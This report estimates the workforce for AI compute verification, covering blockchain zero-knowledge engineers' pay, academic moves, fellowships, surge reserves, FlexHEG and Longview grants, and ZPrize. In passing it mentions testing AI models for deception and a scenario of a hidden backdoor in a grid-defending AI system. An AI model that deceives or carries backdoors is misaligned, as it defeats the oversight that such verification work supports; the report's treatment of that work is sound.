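The jobs range from research to routine engineering. Ava Labs' *Applied Cryptographer, AvaCloud* (2026) covers everything from reading new papers to maintaining finished code. Succinct's *Senior ZKP Engineer* involves making SP1 faster, at a company that had 17 employees and had raised $55 million. Etherealize's *Applied ZK Engineer* involves designing privacy features for financial firms. CertiK's *Zero-Knowledge Cryptography Expert* is at a company that audits blockchain software. ZipRecruiter's *Zk Engineer* (2026) includes a job at Axiom, another company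 that builds proofs.

| Employer | Advert seen | Salary range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| CertiK | January 2026 | $120,000–$220,000 | $170,000 |
| Axiom | June 2026 | $125,000–$250,000 | $187,500 |
| Ava Labs | April 2026 | $155,000–$238,000 | $196,500 |
| Succinct | March 2026 | $175,000–$225,000 | $200,000 |
| Etherealize | June 2025 | $180,000–$280,000 | $230,000 |

The midpoints average about $197,000, well below Nvidia's $235,750 for a level 4 hardware security engineer and almost the same as the $200,000 assumed earlier for a verification nonprofit. Five adverts are a small sample, and they differ in seniority. But a nonprofit might be able to match a blockchain company's salary even if it could not compete with a chipmaker's.

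If proof engineers were extremely scarce, employers would probably offer them more than other programmers, but the adverts show no sign of this. Coinbase's *Senior Staff Software Engineer, Data Platform* (2026), which is not a cryptography job, pays $253,895 to $298,700. That job is more senior and at a larger company, so the comparison is loose. Small companies may also pay specialists mainly in shares and tokens.

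Ava Labs offers tokens and shares in addition to salary, while Succinct and Etherealize offer shares. Tokens are digital assets that a blockchain company or its network issues, and employees can sell them once they receive them and any restrictions end. Neither Ava Labs nor Succinct says how much it offers.

Tokens are a less reliable form of pay than salary. Protos' *StarkWare fires staff after Starknet revenue collapses 98%* reports that Starknet's token briefly traded at $4.41 in early 2024 and had fallen to $0.033 by the time of StarkWare's 2026 layoffs. Tokens worth $100,000 at the peak would have been worth about $750. Cryptoast's *Échec des layer 2* reports that the token of zkSync, a competing network, had lost 96.5 per cent from its peak by June 2026. Few employees could have sold at the peak, because companies usually release tokens to staff over several years. A nonprofit's cash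 offer is therefore easier to accept after a crash than during a boom, when colleagues may be getting rich.

### Are universities losing their teachers?

The argument that the industry takes cryptographers away is strongest for senior academics. A postdoctoral researcher typically earns at most about half the average midpoint above, and a company can also put a researcher's ideas to use sooner. A professor who invents a proof system may wait years for anyone to build a version that works outside the laboratory, while several blockchain networks already rely on SP1, whose code Succinct publishes.

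Several prominent researchers have moved from universities to the blockchain industry. Justin Thaler, a specialist in proof systems, joined Georgetown University's computer science faculty in 2016 and later joined the research group of the venture capital firm a16z crypto full time, according to the firm's announcement, *Justin Thaler*. Jens Groth, who invented a widely used family of short proofs, was a professor at University College London and later became chief scientist of the startup Nexus. Leo Fan left Rutgers University to found Cysic, which develops chips for producing proofs, as he discusses in an interview republished by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC.

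Losing a professor also reduces the number of people who enter the field later. If she normally has five doctoral students and each takes five years, she trains about one specialist a year, or about 20 over twenty years. That is half as many as the 40 people worldwide who, by the earlier rough estimate, could lead zero-knowledge work for verification.

But some academics join the industry without leaving their universities. Riad Wahby runs the blockchain company Cubist and is an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon, according to Blockworks' *Riad Wahby*. ZKProof's *Eran Tromer* lists Tromer as a Boston University professor and the founder of a company that builds privacy technology for blockchains. Academics who do this remain at the university as teachers, although they have less time for students.

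Nobody seems to have surveyed how many cryptographers have left universities for blockchain companies. The evidence is a handful of well-known cases, which do not show what these people would otherwise have done. Jason Morton, a mathematician at Penn State, was on leave to build a startup when he spoke to Fortune (2023). The startup makes EZKL, a tool for proving the output of machine-learning models, so the move brought him closer to AI verification.

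### What has blockchain money produced?

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs in 1985, but the subject remained mostly theoretical for about three decades. The first large commercial use was Zcash, a digital currency launched in 2016 that can hide who pays whom. Before then, hardly anyone could have made a living building fast provers. By May 2026, web3.career's *Zero Knowledge (ZK) Jobs* listed 760 jobs. The board applies the label loosely, so many of them probably require little cryptography, but even a small fraction of 760 would be more jobs than there are in AI verification.

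The industry has also paid for work that zkML developers use. EZKL relies on Halo2, an open-source proof library first written for Zcash. Ulrich Haböck was working in the blockchain industry when he devised the LogUp lookup method. Without this work, the teams behind recent AI provers would have had to develop many basic components themselves.

Companies and foundations pay for some training too. Stanford's Center for Blockchain Research opened in 2018 with money from the Ethereum Foundation and several companies. Thaler helped teach a free online course on zero-knowledge proofs in 2023. RareSkills, the website where Etherealize and CertiK advertised, sells a course on the subject.

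The Ethereum Foundation, the nonprofit that supports Ethereum's development, lists six researchers on its cryptography team, three of whom name zero-knowledge or similar proofs among their subjects. The Ethereum Foundation (2025) also offered internships of about 12 weeks for the summer of 2026, including some in cryptography research. The foundation's *Protocol Snarkification Intern* describes a post with a team that applies formal verification to proofs of Ethereum's own rules, which is close to the review work that zkML needs. Twelve weeks may be enough for a good student to make one useful contribution, but not to learn to design proof systems.

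University research on blockchain problems does not always depend on the industry. In November 2025, IACR (2025), the academic cryptographers' association, advertised a postdoctoral post at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria that could include work on blockchains. A separate research project could fund about a year of it. ZKProof, a group that develops standards for zero-knowledge proofs, published speaker biographies, one of which lists support from the donor Open Philanthropy, Google and the US National Science Foundation. So not everyone who learned to build these proofs during the boom owes that training to blockchain money.

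### What have the zkML companies done?

*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) identifies EZKL and Orion as the leading tools for using machine-learning proofs on blockchains, and outside researchers have tested both in complete deployments. But academics wrote most of the early systems for larger models, including zkLLM, the training prover Kaizen and the compiler ZKML. For image recognition, ZKML's proofs were up to five times faster to produce and 22 times smaller than those of earlier systems. ZKML also handled the small language model GPT-2 and Twitter's recommendation system.

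Few of these companies publish salaries. In 2024, OpenBlock, which proves results about data and models, advertised for an *Applied Cryptographer* at $140,000 to $200,000. It asked for at least three years' experience, as Ava Labs does, and listed machine learning among the skills. OpenBlock wanted a rarer combination of skills for slightly less money than Ava Labs now offers.

Commercial demand still seems weak. *Beyond Training* (2026) found no zkML product from any of the four AI vendors it examined and concluded that the method needs more research before anyone can use it at frontier scale. FlashProve shows that an AI laboratory is now working on the problem, but a prototype creates few jobs. The overhead of proving also discourages customers. *zkComposer* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkGPT, took 147.7 seconds to prove a reply that took less than a tenth of a second to generate,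 although newer systems have much less overhead.

A blockchain could increase demand for cryptographers by paying for proofs directly. *Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference* (2026) proposes a network where users submit questions and computers compete to run the model and prove the answer. The first to produce a valid block of results receives the fees. If a network like this attracted paying users, its operators would want faster AI provers and would have money to hire people to build them. It might also compete with verification projects for the same few zkML specialists.

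### Could a blockchain engineer prove an AI model's work?

An engineer who moved from blockchains to AI verification would keep the mathematics but face a different problem.

| Feature | Typical blockchain proof | Proof for a frontier AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | An ordinary program, very roughly a billion steps for a block of transactions | Over 100 trillion multiplications for 4,096 tokens through a 32-billion-parameter model |
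| Secret data | Often none | The model's weights and perhaps its prompts |
| Checking | Thousands of computers, each of which must do it cheaply | A few governments with large computers |
| Likely attacker | A thief who wants to take money | A state that wants to hide a violation for years |

Some of her existing skills, such as shrinking proofs, would matter less. Blockchain engineers try to keep proofs small because every computer on the network has to check them. Sable's 135 MiB proof would be far too large to put on Ethereum, but a government could easily store and check it. If she kept optimising for proof size out of habit, she might choose a method that made proving slower, and proving time is the more serious obstacle for AI.

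A blockchain engineer may have little experience keeping data secret. Many networks that call their proofs "zero-knowledge" publish the transactions anyway and use the proofs only because they are short. An engineer on such a network may never have had to check whether a proof leaks information. Someone who has worked on Zcash, or on privacy features for banks, would be better prepared to protect a model's weights.

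The two fields also differ in how much they can trust a proof system's setup. Some blockchain systems begin with a ceremony in which several people combine secret random numbers and then destroy them. The participants could forge proofs together only if all of them kept copies, so two rival governments could rely on a ceremony in which both took part. They could also use a "transparent" system, which needs no secrets. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) lists transparent setup among five properties that matter for checking AI systems, along with short proofs and resistance to quantum computers. Proof engineers already know these trade-offs well.

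Blockchain cryptographers are also used to having their systems attacked. Ava Labs wants its cryptographer to model threats, test code with unexpected inputs and work with outside auditors, all of which would be valuable on a verification project. Thieves usually reveal the flaws they exploit, because the money disappears, but a state could exploit a flaw in a verification system without revealing it. Engineers would therefore have to find more of the mistakes before deployment.

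Most blockchain engineers lack experience with neural networks, and neither Ava Labs nor Succinct asks for it. The engineers who speed up proofs on specialised hardware are probably closest to what zkML needs. The Block's *Paradigm co-leads $24 million Series A for ZKP infrastructure startup Irreducible* describes several companies in this business. Irreducible had 25 employees and ran its proofs on reprogrammable chips, Ingonyama used graphics processors, and Fabric Cryptography and Cysic were designing new chips. Their engineers would still have to learn how rounding affects a model's answers, but they already know how to run field arithmetic efficiently on fast chips.

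StarkWare's part in FlashProve is the best evidence that these skills transfer, at least when proof specialists work alongside people who understand AI models. An experienced prover engineer could probably contribute to such a team within months. Leading a new design would take longer, because she would also have to master the numerical side.

### Did the 2026 layoffs free anyone for verification?

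Several blockchain companies cut staff in 2026. StarkWare dismissed about 30 per cent of its employees in April, according to unnamed sources in Globes' *Blockchain co StarkWare lays off 30% of workforce*, though the company did not confirm a number. Matter Labs, which develops zkSync, dismissed an undisclosed number of people in June, The Defiant reported. Syndicate Labs, which built tools for networks that process transactions outside Ethereum, decided to close because the market was shrinking, according to The Block's *Syndicate Labs to wind down operations after five years* (2026). Coinbase cut 14 per cent of its staff, but most people at a large cryptocurrency exchange are not cryptographers.

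Little public information shows where the dismissed specialists went. Matter Labs gave outside recruiters a list of former employees who had agreed to appear on it, so a verification project could have contacted them. Measures of programming activity are less helpful, because an engineer who stops publishing code may still have the same job. In *Crypto Developer Activity Drops 75%*, Hoang (2026) reports that analysts attribute the fall in activity partly to lower token rewards and growing interest in AI, but also to companies doing more of their work in private.

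Even a severe downturn would release only a few people who could lead verification work. If one in ten of the estimated 2,000 zero-knowledge specialists lost their jobs, four of those 200 people could lead a project, at the 2 per cent assumed earlier. The middle estimate of cryptographers available from the whole pool was also four, so hiring all of them would make a real difference. But they would need offers quickly, because other companies are still recruiting, and some can hire people who would struggle to get an American visa. LayerZero Labs, for example, advertised for a cryptographer in Vancouver in May 2026 and offered help with immigration and moving costs.

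The cuts may also reduce the training the industry provides. StarkWare described its restructuring as a shift from operating almost like a research laboratory to focusing on profitable products. Matter Labs still needs cryptographers for its new privacy business with banks, and those cryptographers' experience of keeping data secret would suit AI verification well. But if more companies follow StarkWare, experienced proof engineers will be easier to hire for a while, and fewer beginners will get to learn from them.

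## Do fellowships bring specialists into AI verification?

Fellowships offer another way into the field if companies train fewer beginners. They pay people for a few months or years to do research or work inside a host organisation, usually with a mentor. Some now cover AI verification, but most prepare people to become researchers or policy advisers, and very few prepare them to design secure chips.

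MATS, the research training programme mentioned earlier, offers the closest match for these specialists. MATS's *Systems Security* describes a track for people with deep expertise in security or low-level systems, and strong past candidates have come from chip design and cryptography research. One mentor offers projects on verification using zero-knowledge proofs or trusted execution environments, the isolated parts of a chip on which confidential computing relies. Another group looks for information leaks from AI chips, network switches, power supplies and chillers. MATS's *Lucid Computing* describes a stream at the startup that runs the H100 test site. Fellows in this stream might attack secure enclaves or work on proving which country a chip is in.

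SPAR is a part-time programme open to undergraduates. Many participants have no research experience, according to its *Research program for AI risks*. Its spring 2026 list has 137 projects, about nine of which directly concern verification. One is about whether existing AI chips are secure enough for a treaty, and another is about whether a verifier can recognise training when the chips' owner disguises it.

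| Programme | Length | Pay | Size | Verification places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks, with a possible 6–12 months more | $6,400 a month, then $7,680 | 631 alumni so far | A systems security track, size not given |
| SPAR, spring 2026 | A few months, part-time | Not given | 137 projects | About 9 projects |
| IAPS AI Policy Fellowship, 2026 | 3 months | $15,000 or $22,000 in total | Not given | None listed |
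| Horizon Fellowship | 1–2 years | $78,000–$190,000+ a year | Not given | None listed |
| AI Rapid Response Fellowship, 2026 | 1 year | $170,000–$200,000+, or from $250,000 for senior fellows | Not given | None listed |
| US Tech Force | 2 years | $150,000–$200,000 a year | About 1,000 | None listed |

The Horizon Fellowship, whose terms Rutgers University advertises, places people in government offices and think tanks. The nonprofit that runs it, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, also offers the AI Rapid Response Fellowship for people who can be useful in a federal office from the first day. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) gives the second fellowship's salaries and lists examples of the expertise Horizon wants, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and US–China policy. Chip design and cryptography are not among the examples,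 though Horizon also accepts people from related fields.

A firmware engineer who won a fellowship would probably not spend the year on verification. Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* explains that certain agencies now lead on AI security because recent models have changed cybersecurity in particular. The agency that defends civilian government networks has lost about a third of its staff in a year, so it could easily assign her to other work.

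Tech Force is much larger, but its purpose is to modernise the government's ageing computer systems. FedScoop's *OSTP’s Kratsios touts ‘incredible’ interest in Tech Force* reports that more than 35,000 people expressed interest. Federal News Network's *Trump administration builds on Tech Force model to recruit IT workers* (2026) reports that the government has had a net loss of about 16,700 technology staff under the Trump administration. A full cohort of 1,000 would replace about 6 per cent of that loss.

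### What happened to past fellows?

MATS publishes the most about its results. It claims that 75 per cent of the alumni who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security, that 10 per cent have co-founded active AI safety startups, and that it has more than 215 publications to its record. In its announcement for summer 2026, MATS put the first figure at about 80 per cent and named six of the startups, including Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. None of the six seems to work mainly on chip security or proofs of AI computation.

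Neither announcement gives a response rate. If MATS heard from 80 per cent of its alumni and all the others had left the field, the true share would be 60 per cent, not 75. The category is also very broad. Someone who studies the inner workings of language models counts as a success for MATS but does nothing to relieve the shortage of firmware engineers.

There is at least one clear example in verification. Cankaya, who co-wrote the network tap proposal described earlier, has a master's degree in physics and did research through both SPAR and MATS. So fellowships can help a capable outsider reach useful work on verification, at least in the parts that do not require years of chip design.

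Placement rates don't measure how many fellows would have entered the field anyway, which matters because fellowships select people who already want the work and are good at it. If 75 of 100 fellows stay in the field, and 40 of 100 applicants who narrowly missed a place also get in by another route, the fellowship accounts for only about 35 of the 75 careers. Programmes could measure this by following the applicants they almost accepted, but none of the programmes in the table appear to have published such a comparison.

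Fellowships add people to the field only when employers have money for more staff than they can find, or when fellows start their own projects. If a startup can afford one firmware engineer and hires a former fellow instead of an engineer from a phone company, the field is no larger than it would have been.

### Training a student, retraining a specialist or borrowing an engineer

A few months is too short to learn chip or proof design, so what a programme can achieve depends mostly on the skills its participants already have. The costs below are rough estimates based on the pay figures in earlier sections.

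| Route | Time before she can lead | Cost | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a student | About 8 years | $500,000 for a doctorate | A chipmaker may hire her first |
| Retrain an adjacent specialist | 1–2 years | About $435,000 at chipmaker pay | She may return to her old field |
| Borrow a senior engineer | 3–6 months to hire, longer with a clearance | $250,000–$400,000 a year | She leaves when the loan ends |

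The student spends five of the eight years on a doctorate and three in industry, long enough to see one chip from design to release. The doctorate costs an assumed $100,000 a year for her stipend, tuition and laboratory work. If she started in autumn 2027, she would be ready in 2035. A cryptographer might need less time in industry, because she can test a proof system on a computer the day she writes it.

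A specialist from an adjacent field already has practical experience and mainly has to learn how verification differs from her old work. A fellowship on MATS's terms would pay her about $110,000 over 12 weeks and a full year's extension. The level 4 chipmaker engineer in the earlier example would have earned about $435,000 in that time, including shares, so she would give up about $325,000. MATS also covers housing and meals during the main programme, but these make up little of the difference. A blockchain engineer on a $197,000 salary would give up only about $130,000, not counting any tokens, so the same fellowship is much more likely to attract cryptographers than chip designers.

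MATS has raised its stipend by 28 per cent from the $5,000 a month it offered in its autumn 2026 programme. The increase makes a real difference to a recent graduate, but to recruit experienced chip engineers, a programme would probably have to match most of their pay. The Rapid Response Fellowship comes closer to doing this.

Borrowing staff from companies is the quickest way to bring in specialists. Jacobs, in *The Trump administration wants Silicon Valley to fix federal tech*, reports that companies will provide about 100 experienced managers to Tech Force, and that officials were drafting ethics rules to let people on loan keep their stock options. A similar arrangement could bring in chip security engineers, but the companies would have to agree to release people they badly need.

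One-year placements suit short tasks better than long ones. A specialist who breaks into hardware can test a finished device in a few months, but a three-year design project would need three engineers in succession. If each spent her first three months learning the design, the project would lose nine of its 36 months of work. Longer placements would waste less time, and the Horizon Fellowship can last two years. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) describes a new level for people with at least 12 years' experience, but these senior fellows will typically lead teams and advise officials rather than build anything.

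### How many experienced people would there be after five years?

By a rough calculation, current fellowships might provide about 40 places a year for work on verification. MATS's published total rose from 446 people to 631 between the announcements for summer 2026 and winter 2027. If that increase of 185 represents two cohorts, the three cohorts MATS now runs each year would have about 280 fellows. If 7 per cent of them work on verification, the same share as in SPAR's project list, MATS would provide about 20 places a year. The other 20 are an assumed total for all other programmes, including the ERA, Pivotal and Astra fellowships.

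| Step | Assumption | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Verification places over five years | 40 a year | 200 |
| Stay in AI safety or security | 75% | 150 |
| Work on verification in particular | Half | 75 |
| Build hardware or proof systems | One third | 25 |
| Have at least three years' experience by the end | First two yearly intakes of five | 10 |
| Would not have entered without a fellowship | Half | 5 |

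Five people would be a useful addition to the 16 available leaders in the middle estimate given earlier. If each could direct four others, together they could run one project about the size of FlexHEG. But three years is only about one chip cycle, so some of them would not be ready to lead.

The weakest assumption is that one third go on to build hardware or proof systems. No programme publishes this share, and it could easily be lower, because many verification projects for fellows produce policy papers. The MATS stream on AI verification, for example, asks for strong analytical and writing skills and does not mention chip design. The estimate of ten experienced builders would fall to three if the share were one tenth and rise to 20 if it were two thirds. MATS's figure of 75 per cent is also probably too high for this purpose, because many of the alumni it covers left the programme recently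 and have had little time to change careers.

The calculation treats all the fellows as beginners. If all 25 builders had already worked for years in chip or proof engineering, then after five years the programmes would have 25 experienced people instead of ten. Getting the same number from beginners would take two and a half times as many places. A programme with money to spare would probably gain more by raising its pay enough to attract experienced engineers than by admitting more students.

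More fellowship places would also require more mentors, and the same few people keep appearing as mentors. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, supervises four of the seven projects SPAR labels compute governance. Gabriel Kulp offers a SPAR project on information leaking from AI chips. Kulp's co-author Baker mentors the MATS verification stream for about an hour a week.

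Mentoring fellows on research projects takes a manageable amount of time. If a program takes forty fellows a year in three cohorts, about 13 need mentoring at once. If each needs five hours a week and all 16 available leaders help, each leader spends about four hours a week. Enclosure design is harder to teach this way because people learn it from real devices. A fellow who speaks to her mentor once a week on a video call misses the daily work beside an experienced engineer that beginners can get at a chipmaker.

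Fellows also need hardware they are allowed to damage. MATS offers technical fellows up to $16,000 a month for computing, which is plenty for renting AI chips to test a proof system, but no cloud company will let a customer drill into a rented server. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends shared hardware testbeds for government, industry and nonprofits, and trainees could use these too.

### Who could the government call in a crisis?

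Some problems would be too urgent for even a year of retraining. Suppose that, under a future treaty, the meters at a Chinese data centre recorded more power use than its declared work could explain. The US government would want specialists to examine the evidence within days, before accusing China of cheating.

*Building AI Surge Capacity*, published by the Institute for Law and AI in November 2025, examines how to find AI specialists at short notice. It considers seven possible crises, including the theft of a powerful model and a hidden backdoor in an AI system defending the electricity grid. The government would face the same delays in hiring and security clearance in a treaty dispute, though the paper does not include one among the seven.

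LawAI makes six proposals. Agencies should list the AI security skills of their existing staff, and the government should create a reserve corps of outside experts. It should also write crisis clauses into contracts and keep some experts on retainer. Congress or the federal personnel agency should make it easier to hire from private companies. Clearances should be faster, with more consistent rules on past drug use. Agencies should have recruiters who can judge technical candidates.

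LawAI thinks only the reserve corps might be enough by itself. The government would vet members and give them clearances in advance, which would remove the longest delays. It would also train them together and call them up for short periods, with pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists.

LawAI prefers temporary staff partly because hundreds of permanent specialists at competitive salaries would cost too much. That objection is weaker for verification, which needs so few specialists. Twenty engineers at $400,000 each would cost $8 million a year, so federal pay limits are a bigger obstacle than the budget. A small permanent team could also keep up with the verification equipment, and reservists could join it when it needed more people.

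LawAI divides the talent it wants for the reserve into eight categories, and its summary of the hardware category covers monitoring chip use and shutting systems down. An agency that followed this summary closely when recruiting could overlook secure-chip designers and cryptographers, who would be best placed to judge whether someone had forged a device's records.

The US government has since adopted the general idea. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required the personnel agency to start work within 120 days on an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of experts from outside government. CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the deadline was 3 October. The agency does not appear to have announced a launch. Small Wars Journal (2026) calls the reserve novel and untested,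 and predicts difficulties with clearances, private-sector pay and conflicts over intellectual property.

Conflicts over intellectual property could be especially awkward in verification. An Nvidia engineer may be the best person to judge whether someone has altered an Nvidia chip, but she might need her employer's confidential designs to do it, and China could not check her conclusion without seeing them. Her employer might also refuse to release her, because a crisis serious enough to call up reservists would probably keep its own security staff busy. Even if she arrived the next morning, she could only examine the meters and enclosures already in place, and she might find no reliable evidence if nobody had built good ones before the dispute.

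## Do grants and prizes enlarge the pool, or bid for the same people?

Someone has to pay for that equipment long before a dispute begins, and private donors have made several of the largest early grants. This money may mostly raise the pay of existing experts. The number of people who can design a tamper-resistant enclosure is limited in the short term, so the recipients of a new grant may hire them away from projects funded by earlier grants. Higher pay should attract beginners in time, but they need years of practice before they can lead a design.

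Suppose a donor gives $10 million for three years of work and each engineer costs $400,000 a year. The grant pays for about eight engineers. A second donor gives the same amount. If enough engineers will move into the field at that price, the two projects together employ about 17. If only the first eight can do the work, the donors outbid each other until an engineer costs $800,000 a year, and the field gains nobody. The likely result is somewhere in between. If competition raised the cost to $500,000, the $20 million would pay for about 13 engineers, and a fifth of the money would go to higher pay.

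A grant adds to the AI verification workforce when it recruits someone from outside the field, but not when it moves an engineer from one verification project to another. For example, persuading a phone company's engineer to work on AI chips adds someone to AI verification, even though the total number of hardware security engineers in the world stays the same.

Grants of this size could hardly raise pay across the industry. At $400,000 each, the 6,000 hardware security specialists in the earlier middle estimate would cost their employers $2.4 billion a year. Grants of $10 million over three years come to about $3.3 million a year, or 0.14 per cent of that. But the same estimate included only 12 available hardware specialists who could lead verification work, and a few projects could easily find themselves bidding for those 12.

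### Which evidence would settle it?

| Evidence | If money is lacking | If people are lacking |
|---|---|---|
| Funded posts at industry pay | They fill within a few months | They stay empty |
| Pay for verification work | It stays below industry pay | It rises faster than pay for similar engineers |
| Calls for grant proposals | Funders turn down good proposals | Funders have money left over, or support weak projects |

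These signs can mislead. Rising pay, for example, may only mean that AI laboratories are hiring. A project can also lack both things at once, for different jobs. It might have ten good applicants for a firmware post and nobody to direct them.

Job adverts contain too little information about shares and unfilled posts to show whether grants and prizes enlarge the pool or bid for the same people. Amodo, Lucid Computing and RAND were all recruiting in May 2026, so some money was available. The grant calls are the best remaining evidence.

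### Who received the FlexHEG money?

In its *Application Announcement* (2024), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which coordinates grants for several donors, invited proposals for FlexHEG research and expected to distribute $1–4 million. It wanted prototypes within 12 months. It hoped to bring components from levels 2–4 to levels 6–7 on a common nine-level scale of technical maturity, roughly from a concept or laboratory test to a prototype that works in realistic conditions.

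The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists the results. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave $2.7 million, the Future of Life Institute gave $1 million, and Blake Borgeson gave $0.4 million. The last column below shows how much labour each grant would buy at $400,000 per person-year if the recipient spent it all on staff.

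| Recipient | Type | Grant | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodo Design | Company | $1,229,000 | 3.1 |
| Earendil, security layers project | Company | $778,000 | 1.9 |
| Earendil, standards infrastructure project | Company | $564,000 | 1.4 |
| University of Southern California | University | $512,000 | 1.3 |
| TamperSec | Company | $461,000 | 1.2 |
| Oregon State University | University | $271,000 | 0.7 |
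| Worcester Polytechnic Institute and University of Massachusetts Amherst | Universities | $233,000 | 0.6 |
| Mila | Research institute | $29,000 | 0.1 |
| Center for AI Safety | Nonprofit | $22,000 | 0.1 |

The total of $4.1 million was slightly above the range the fund had planned. If good applicants had been scarce, the donors would probably have spent less than they expected. This suggests that a lack of money was a tighter limit than a lack of good applicants in 2024, at least for research on components. The evidence would be stronger if the fund had published the number and quality of the proposals it rejected. The fund also extended its deadline to 6 October, which may mean that too few proposals had arrived, or only that applicants wanted more time.

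Companies received 74 per cent of the money. All of Tallinn's share went to companies, while the Future of Life Institute's went to universities and nonprofits. Grants to companies and to universities affect the pool differently. Amodo was already a hardware engineering firm, so its grant could move experienced engineers onto verification within weeks. The three university grants total about $1 million, which would pay for ten student-years, or two complete doctorates, at the $100,000 a year assumed earlier for a doctoral student.

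The fund also told applicants that it would often be interested in "trading money for speed", and it proposed extra awards for finishing early. A team rushing to finish will look for someone experienced, because it cannot train a beginner in 12 months. Hiring that person from a phone company still adds someone to the verification field, but if she comes from another FlexHEG grantee, the speed award has only paid to move her between two projects with the same goal.

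The list of grants names organisations but not their staff, so it can't show whom they hired or from where. Some recipients have stayed in the field. Amodo is running its pilot, and the Center for AI Safety and Worcester Polytechnic were both involved in the San Francisco workshop. Funders could learn much more with almost no effort by asking each grantee where its new employees worked before and whether they stayed after the grant ended.

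Other grants pay for work that needs related skills. Longterm Wiki's *To support work on prototyping flexible hardware-enabled [chip] governors, or “FlexHEGs”*, an entry on a website that compiles grants from other sources, lists a further $500,000 from Tallinn to the company Saturn Data. According to Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation*, the donor Open Philanthropy recommended $10.9 million over two years for OpenMined's work on testing AI models inside secure hardware, more than twice the whole FlexHEG round. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $3.8 million to a team that is building open-source tools for designing cryptographic chips, led by NYU Tandon, New York University's engineering school, with partners at Stanford and the City University of New York. Such tools could help more people enter the field by letting researchers share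 designs instead of starting from nothing.

### Did Longview find its founders?

Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, used its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* to look for people as well as projects. The call offered $2–10 million in total and stayed open until June 2025. Applicants could start with 300 words and no developed plan, and Longview would help strong candidates write a proposal or find collaborators.

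One option was a focused research organisation for FlexHEG, whose full-time staff would aim to build working devices within two to three years. Longview asked for people who could found it or join its founding team, and particularly wanted industry experience in designing, manufacturing and securing complex systems. The organisation's first grant could be between $2 million and $10 million, and a grant of $10 million would have used all the funding in the call.

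This search is the clearest sign that leaders were lacking, because if Longview had known of a suitable team, it could have offered that team the money. But suitable people may have existed and been unwilling to lead the organisation. An engineer who left a chipmaker to found it would give up unvested shares for two or three years of funding, with no guarantee of a second grant.

Longview does not appear to have published a list of recipients from its hardware call, so it is unclear whether it found any founders or spent the full amount. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* says that a separate fund supported 18 organisations working on AI between December 2024 and September 2025. Longview offers that fund's spending report to prospective donors of more than $100,000. A similar report on the hardware call, with the number of fundable proposals and the reasons candidates withdrew, would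 probably do more than any salary survey to show whether such funding enlarges the pool or bids for the same people.

The two calls suggest that building components and combining them face different constraints. The 2024 round attracted enough credible component projects to use up its money, while the 2025 funder still needed someone to bring such components together in one organisation. This evidence is weak because it comes from only two funders, but it fits the earlier estimate of a fairly large pool of people in adjacent fields and very few available leaders.

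### How many engineers would the money buy?

The answer depends heavily on what each engineer costs. The table assumes that an offer with benefits costs $250,000 a year from a nonprofit, $400,000 from a chipmaker and $700,000 from an AI laboratory, and that all the money goes to staff over three years.

| Budget | At $250,000 | At $400,000 | At $700,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
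| $4.1 million | 5.5 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| $10 million | 13.3 | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| $30 million | 40.0 | 25.0 | 14.3 |

If each engineer costs $400,000 a year, as at a chipmaker, $10 million pays for 25 person-years. Petrie and Aarne's low estimate for FlexHEG is 42 person-years, so Longview's largest grant could have started such an organisation but probably not finished the device. At $250,000 a year, the same money would cover 40 person-years, if enough engineers accepted that pay.

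An essay from the Institute for Progress proposes spending about $30 million over three years, which would pay for 75 person-years at a chipmaker's staff costs. It argues for one dedicated programme because disconnected academic grants tend to produce slow, scattered work with little relevance to the newest chips. The programme would aim to bring a complete system to level 5 or 6 on the maturity scale. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had hoped to get components a level higher in a third of the time with about a seventh of the money. A complete system is harder to build than a component, but the gap still suggests that the Fund's earlier call was very optimistic.

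### What did ZPrize pay for?

With a prize, the funder doesn't have to choose a team in advance. ZPrize, the blockchain industry's contest for faster zero-knowledge proofs, began in 2022. Twenty-one organisations supported it and offered $7 million, and AMD-Xilinx provided teams with equipment (Haig, *Ethereum Foundation, AMD, Polkadot Launch $7M Competition to Boost Zero-Knowledge Scaling*). Winners had to publish their code. The contest attracted 32 submissions and awarded $4,415,000, or 63 per cent of the original offer (Shakyawar, 2022, *ZPrize Awards $4.4M To Foster Zero-knowledge Proofs*).

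Fist and colleagues cite average speed gains of 2.3 to 11.3 times, and up to 150 times in one category. The size of a gain depends partly on how good the starting program was. Tower Research's *Snarkify Wins E2E Acceleration Prize at ZPrize* shows that the 150-fold gain came from software that runs in a web browser, measured against one company's existing version. In the same edition of ZPrize, the winning program for graphics processors improved on its benchmark by only 17.5 per cent, according to Binance's *Annual ZPrize Winners Announced Highlighting Innovations in Zero Knowledge Cryptography* (2024).

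Most of these gains also apply to a single step of a proof. A popular target was multi-scalar multiplication, in which the prover multiplies each of many points on an elliptic curve by its own number and adds up the results. Jane Street, a trading firm whose engineers entered the contest, puts this step at roughly 70 per cent of proving time in a common type of proof. If it becomes five times faster, the whole proof takes

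0.30 + 0.70 ÷ 5 = 0.44

of its former time, so it is only 2.3 times faster. Even a 150-fold gain would make the whole proof just 3.3 times faster.

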